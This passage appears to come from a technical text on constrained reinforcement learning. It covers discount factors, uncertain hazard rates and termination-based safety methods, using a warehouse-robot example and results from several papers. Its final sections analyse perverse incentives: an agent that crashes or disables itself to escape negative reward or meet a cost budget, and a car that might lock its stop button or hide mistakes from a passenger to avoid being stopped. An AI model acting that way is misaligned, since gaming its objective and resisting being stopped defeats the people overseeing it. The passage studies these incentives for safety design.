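If the failure hazard is constant, the designer can keep γ = 0.99 and reduce the budget. To hold the hazard to at most h*, the constant-hazard formula gives

δ = h* / (1 − γ(1 − h*)).

For the warehouse robot, a 1% chance of failure in a year corresponds to h* = 3.2 × 10^−11 per step. At γ = 0.99 the budget must then be 3.2 × 10^−9. The alternative is to leave the budget at 1% and raise γ until the mean life is one year. Both choices give the same result for a constant hazard, but they treat delayed failures very differently:

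| γ | Budget δ | Failure within a year at the largest constant hazard allowed | Earliest time at which a certain failure meets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | over 99.99% | 46 seconds |
| 0.99 | 3.2 × 10^−9 | 1% | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 3.2 × 10^−7 | 1% | 4.2 hours |
| 1 − 3.2 × 10^−9 | 1% | 1% | 4.6 years |

Reducing the budget by a factor of three million delays the earliest time at which the constraint permits certain failure by only two and a half minutes, whereas raising γ extends the protection in proportion to the new horizon. With a mean life of one year and a 1% budget, the probability of failure in the first year can't exceed 2.7%, however the robot distributes the risk. Lowering this limit to 1% would require a budget of 0.37%.

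Early harm also counts when γ is high, whereas it does not affect a long-run average. This is partly why Reinhardt and colleagues prefer discounting. With a mean lifetime of one year, a collision in the first minute or the second week has nearly its full weight.

Tightening the budget is reasonable when harm follows quickly from its cause and the hazard doesn't change with time. A robot whose only danger is hitting nearby people may fit. For overheating or a gradually overloaded shelf, the designer would also have to reapply the tightened budget at later stages of the run.

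Neither adjustment reduces the evidence needed to support the safety claim. Suppose the owner wants to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure in a year is at most 1%, and testing produces no failures. If the hazard is constant, this takes about 300 robot-years of operation, which is about 300 runs averaging one year each with the high γ, or about 940 million runs averaging ten seconds each with γ = 0.99. The short runs are easier to simulate in parallel, but they would miss failures that take minutes or months to develop.

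### A longer horizon for cost than for reward

Only the cost needs a γ that matches the deployment. A designer can keep 0.99 for the reward, so that the robot still learns quickly to deliver parcels, and use a larger factor for the cost. This would exclude route A, which ends in a fall after 50 seconds, because the fall would count almost in full.

However, unequal discount factors change which policies are optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz prove in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* that an optimal policy eventually settles on a final rule. When the cost has the larger factor and the cost limit affects the choice of policy, that rule minimises cost and uses reward, if at all, only to break ties.

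A warehouse robot's final rule may be to stop working. Suppose that working has a failure hazard of 10^−9 per step and parking has none. The cost factor assumes a mean life of one year, and the budget is 1%. If the robot works all the time, its discounted failure cost is about 0.24, well over the budget. With a reward factor of 0.99, the best plan is to work for about 12 days and then park permanently, because early parcels bring the most reward and late risk counts almost as much as early risk. If the reward and cost factors were equal, the robot could do equally well by working about 3% of the time throughout its life.

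A neural network whose only input is the robot's present state can't follow the 12-day plan, because that input doesn't include how long the robot has been running. It has to use one compromise policy at every age. That policy may suit the owner better than the theoretical optimum, but the reward it is trained on still comes almost entirely from the first minute. A designer who wants useful work throughout the year should therefore check the undiscounted number of deliveries, or raise the reward factor too.

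### When the rate is unknown

The owner may not know how long the deployment will last. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the robot is in a ten-second demonstration and a 50% chance that it will work for a year on average. The probability that it is still running after an hour is almost 50%, because nearly all year-long deployments last that long. The average of the two hazards is about 0.005 per step, which implies a mean life of 20 seconds, so a single γ chosen from that average would give the one-hour mark a weight of practically zero.

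The correct method is to average the survival probabilities rather than the hazards. If λ is the termination rate and p(λ) describes the designer's uncertainty about it, the weight on a cost after t steps is

w(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ.

Sozou (1998) used this approach in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* to explain how people value delayed rewards. A known constant hazard justifies exponential discounting, but experimental subjects make choices consistent with a hazard that falls as the delay grows. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*: many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait for the larger sum if the choice were between day 365 and day 366.

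If p(λ) is an exponential distribution with mean k, the integral gives hyperbolic weights:

w(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

Survival is evidence that the hazard is low. After t steps without termination, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt) per step. With k = 0.01, the expected hazard for a robot that has lasted an hour is about 0.00003 per step.

The form of the uncertainty matters less than whether very low rates are possible. The table compares a known rate with two distributions that have the same mean of 0.01 per step. The uniform distribution allows any rate from 0 to 0.02.

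| Delay | Weight with a known rate | Weight with exponential uncertainty | Weight with uniform uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| One minute | 0.0025 | 0.14 | 0.083 |
| One hour | about 10^−156 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |

For a one-off failure, the heavier tail gives a much better guarantee against delayed failure. The weight at step N is 1/(1 + kN), so a budget of δ implies that the probability of failure by that step is at most δ(1 + kN). With k = 0.01 and δ = 1%, this bound stays below 100% for 16.5 minutes, compared with 46 seconds for geometric weights at γ = 0.99. A budget of 3.2 × 10^−9 keeps the probability of failure within a year to at most 1%, whatever the pattern of hazards, whereas the geometric weights would require one below 10^−1,000,000. This protection makes the limit about 20 times stricter than necessary for a robot with a constant hazard.

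Because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks that end. They also show that standard methods can learn hyperbolic values, because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential ones. Their agent learns values for several discount factors at once and combines them in a weighted sum. A finite set of factors can't reproduce the whole hyperbolic tail, because the combined weights fade exponentially beyond the horizon of the largest factor.

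Pathworld is a simple test environment in which the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. The environment draws an unknown hazard for each episode, and the agent gets nothing if it dies on the way. When the assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. The error of the hyperbolic estimates rose to 0.493 when the assumed mean hazard was twice the true one, and to 0.814 when it was half.

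When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution instead, the advantage of hyperbolic weights was small (0.235 against 0.266 for γ = 0.975). An agent with hyperbolic values improved on a strong baseline in 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned over several horizons and still acted on ordinary discounted values did about as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the extra learning task.

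Averaging over lifetimes also averages risk across the people exposed in short and long deployments. In the 50–50 example, a policy that is safe for the first minute and dangerous later harms almost nobody in the demonstrations, so a 1% overall budget could allow a failure probability of about 2% in the year-long deployments. If the owner expects to learn which kind of deployment it is, a separate limit for the year-long kind is safer.

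### Ending the reward after a violation

Some methods drop the assumption that the end is independent of the agent and make violations bring it closer. After each step, the agent continues to collect reward with a probability α(s, a) that depends on its state s and action a. Its objective is

E[Σ γ^t α_0 α_1 ... α_t r_t],

where α_t is the continuation probability at step t. Safe steps have α = 1. If an unsafe step has α = 0.9, the robot loses 10% of its present reward and of all its expected future reward. The effective discount factor for the step is γα, which can never be larger than γ. These methods therefore add a hazard to the assumed lifetime and can't make it longer.

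Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study cases in which the end is real. In their termination MDP, an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, watches the agent and may stop it. The observer keeps a running total C of costs that the agent doesn't know. The probability of stopping at each step is

ρ(C − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

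where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 6, a passenger with no complaints stops the car with a probability of 0.25% per step. Once the total cost reaches 6, the probability is 50%.

The agent learns the costs by comparing the steps at which the observer stopped it with those at which the observer let it continue. It then adds its estimate of C to the state and uses 1 − ρ(C − b) as the discount factor. When there are no costs, the factor is constant at 1 − ρ(−b), and the model reduces to an ordinary discounted problem over a limited number of steps. (The paper prints ρ(−b) here, but that is the probability of stopping.)

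In a driving game, the passenger disliked it when the car collected coins, and the agent had to learn this from being stopped. The method earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.9 for the best method that didn't estimate the costs. Without the changing discount factor, it earned 6.9. Tennenholtz and colleagues also trained a model of human passengers on 512 terminations chosen by five people. With these simulated passengers, the method earned 8.3 and the best alternative earned 7.4. The scores measure reward collected before the ride ended, so they are only indirect evidence about the passenger's comfort.

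Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use termination as a training device for a four-legged robot. CaT stands for Constraints as Terminations. The simulation continues after a violation, but the algorithm treats part of the future reward as lost. For each constraint i, the lost share is

p_i × (size of the violation / largest recent violation), up to a maximum of p_i,

and the algorithm uses the largest share over all the constraints. For collisions and excessive foot impacts, p_i is 1. For the other constraints, including the torque on a joint, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With p_i = 0.25, a torque violation half as large as the recent maximum costs the robot 12.5% of its present and future reward.

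Partial termination made the task learnable. With more than 60 constraint terms, a version that ended all reward after any violation earned nothing, because the agent got no information about how to recover. In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned an average reward of 682.9 over four training runs and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, while a penalty-based method earned 593.2 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues also transferred policies to a real robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

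CaT has no budget, so the penalty for a violation depends on how much future reward the robot has left to lose. At 1 point a step and γ = 0.99, the robot's discounted future reward is 100 points, and a violation that removes 12.5% of it loses 12.5 points. At γ = 0.999, the same violation loses 125 points. The penalty also shrinks the later the violation occurs. Route A, where the fall at step 500 ends the reward, already has this objective with α = 0 at the fall. The robot still chooses Route A because it scores 99.3 points, against 90 for the safe route.

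### Two meanings of termination

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat CaT as a special case of a general framework. They distinguish two interpretations of a violation that ends the reward: either the robot makes no more decisions ("absorbing state"), or it keeps acting but receives no further credit ("virtual termination").

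The expected reward is the same under both, since uncollected reward counts for nothing in either case. The difference comes from a regularisation term, a charge for choosing actions that differ from those of a reference policy. Let K_t be this charge at step t, κ its weight, and u_t the product of γα over all earlier steps. The objectives are:

Absorbing state: E[Σ u_t (α_t r_t − κK_t)]

Virtual termination: E[Σ u_t α_t r_t] − κE[Σ γ^t K_t]

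With an absorbing state, a violation reduces both later charges and later rewards, while with virtual termination it reduces only the rewards. The absorbing version suits machines that stop after a failure, and the virtual version suits those that keep running and can provide useful data about recovery. In both versions, the update for the expected reward remains a contraction with a factor of at most γ, so the added terminations don't slow worst-case convergence.

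Milosevic and colleagues built one algorithm on each interpretation and trained them for a million steps on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They set α = e^(−λc), where c is the cost of the step, and raised λ from 0 to 0.9 during training. At λ = 0.9, an unsafe step with a cost of 1 leaves only 41% of the present and future reward. The usual limit of 25 on episode cost doesn't appear in this formula, and the results fell well on either side of it:

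| Task | Cost with virtual termination | Cost with absorbing state | Cost with Constrained Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| RacecarCircle | 7.3 | 22.6 | 21.5 |
| PointPush | 13.4 | 80.7 | 18.3 |
| PointGoal | 59.6 | 57.6 | 32.8 |
| CarButton | 303 | 311 | 41.0 |

On the three speed-limited tasks not shown, both new algorithms also stayed far below the limit. On the humanoid task, the absorbing version earned 5,549 points, compared with 881 for Constrained Policy Optimization. The new methods can therefore find policies that are productive and safe. But on CarButton they had more than seven times the cost of Constrained Policy Optimization, which also exceeded the limit. Milosevic and colleagues used one λ schedule for all eight tasks and acknowledge that reaching a particular violation level would require tuning the schedule for each task.

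They don't claim a guarantee that the trained policy meets a limit, but they give a formula for checking it afterwards. Let S be the average of e^(−λC) over many test runs of H steps, where C is the undiscounted number of unsafe steps in a run. Then

P(any unsafe step in H steps) ≤ (1 − S) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

If S is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, the probability of a violation is at most 1.7%. The formula contains no γ, so a violation at the end of the run counts as much as one at the start. A designer can choose H to match an actual shift. Using the share of runs with a violation as a direct estimate is simpler and at least as tight, so the formula is mainly useful when a program has recorded only the continuation probabilities.

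### An agent that prefers the end

An agent that can influence when the task ends may have a reason to end it. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it finishes a long delivery. At γ = 0.99, carrying on indefinitely is worth −100. If a collision is punished by ending all future reward, the agent can improve its total to nearly 0 by crashing immediately.

Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a legged robot with the CaT objective, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 points per step and raises any negative total to zero, so the robot never gains reward by ending the task. But the robot may still take a dangerous shortcut. For it to prefer the safe route to route A, the survival bonus would have to exceed about 14 points per step. If the fall came at step 1,000 instead of step 500, the bonus would have to exceed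 about 2,300 points per step.

The regularisation term can have a similar effect. Milosevic and colleagues show that when the reference policy chooses uniformly among all actions, the absorbing version includes a constant penalty, which they call a living cost, for every decision the agent makes while it survives. If this penalty exceeds the available reward, the agent again has an incentive to end the episode early. They give an example in which leaving out the penalty changes the optimal policy, so a designer can't assume such constants are harmless.

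A real ending can also distort an ordinary cost constraint. Suppose a robot scrapes shelves at an average rate of 0.02 per step. Its discounted cost over an endless run is 2, and the budget is 1. If the robot disables itself after 68 steps, the total falls to 0.99, within the budget. It loses about half its discounted reward, but this may still be the best policy if driving carefully would lose more reward. The designer can prevent this by assigning a cost to any ending that the robot causes, or by limiting scrapes per hour of operation instead of scrapes per run.

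When an agent loses reward because an episode ends, it has the opposite incentive, which is to delay the end. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are compatible goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true in their model, where the agent can delay termination only by reducing the observer's accumulated costs. But the same objective would also reward a car for delaying termination by locking the stop button or hiding its mistakes from the passenger, if it could do either.
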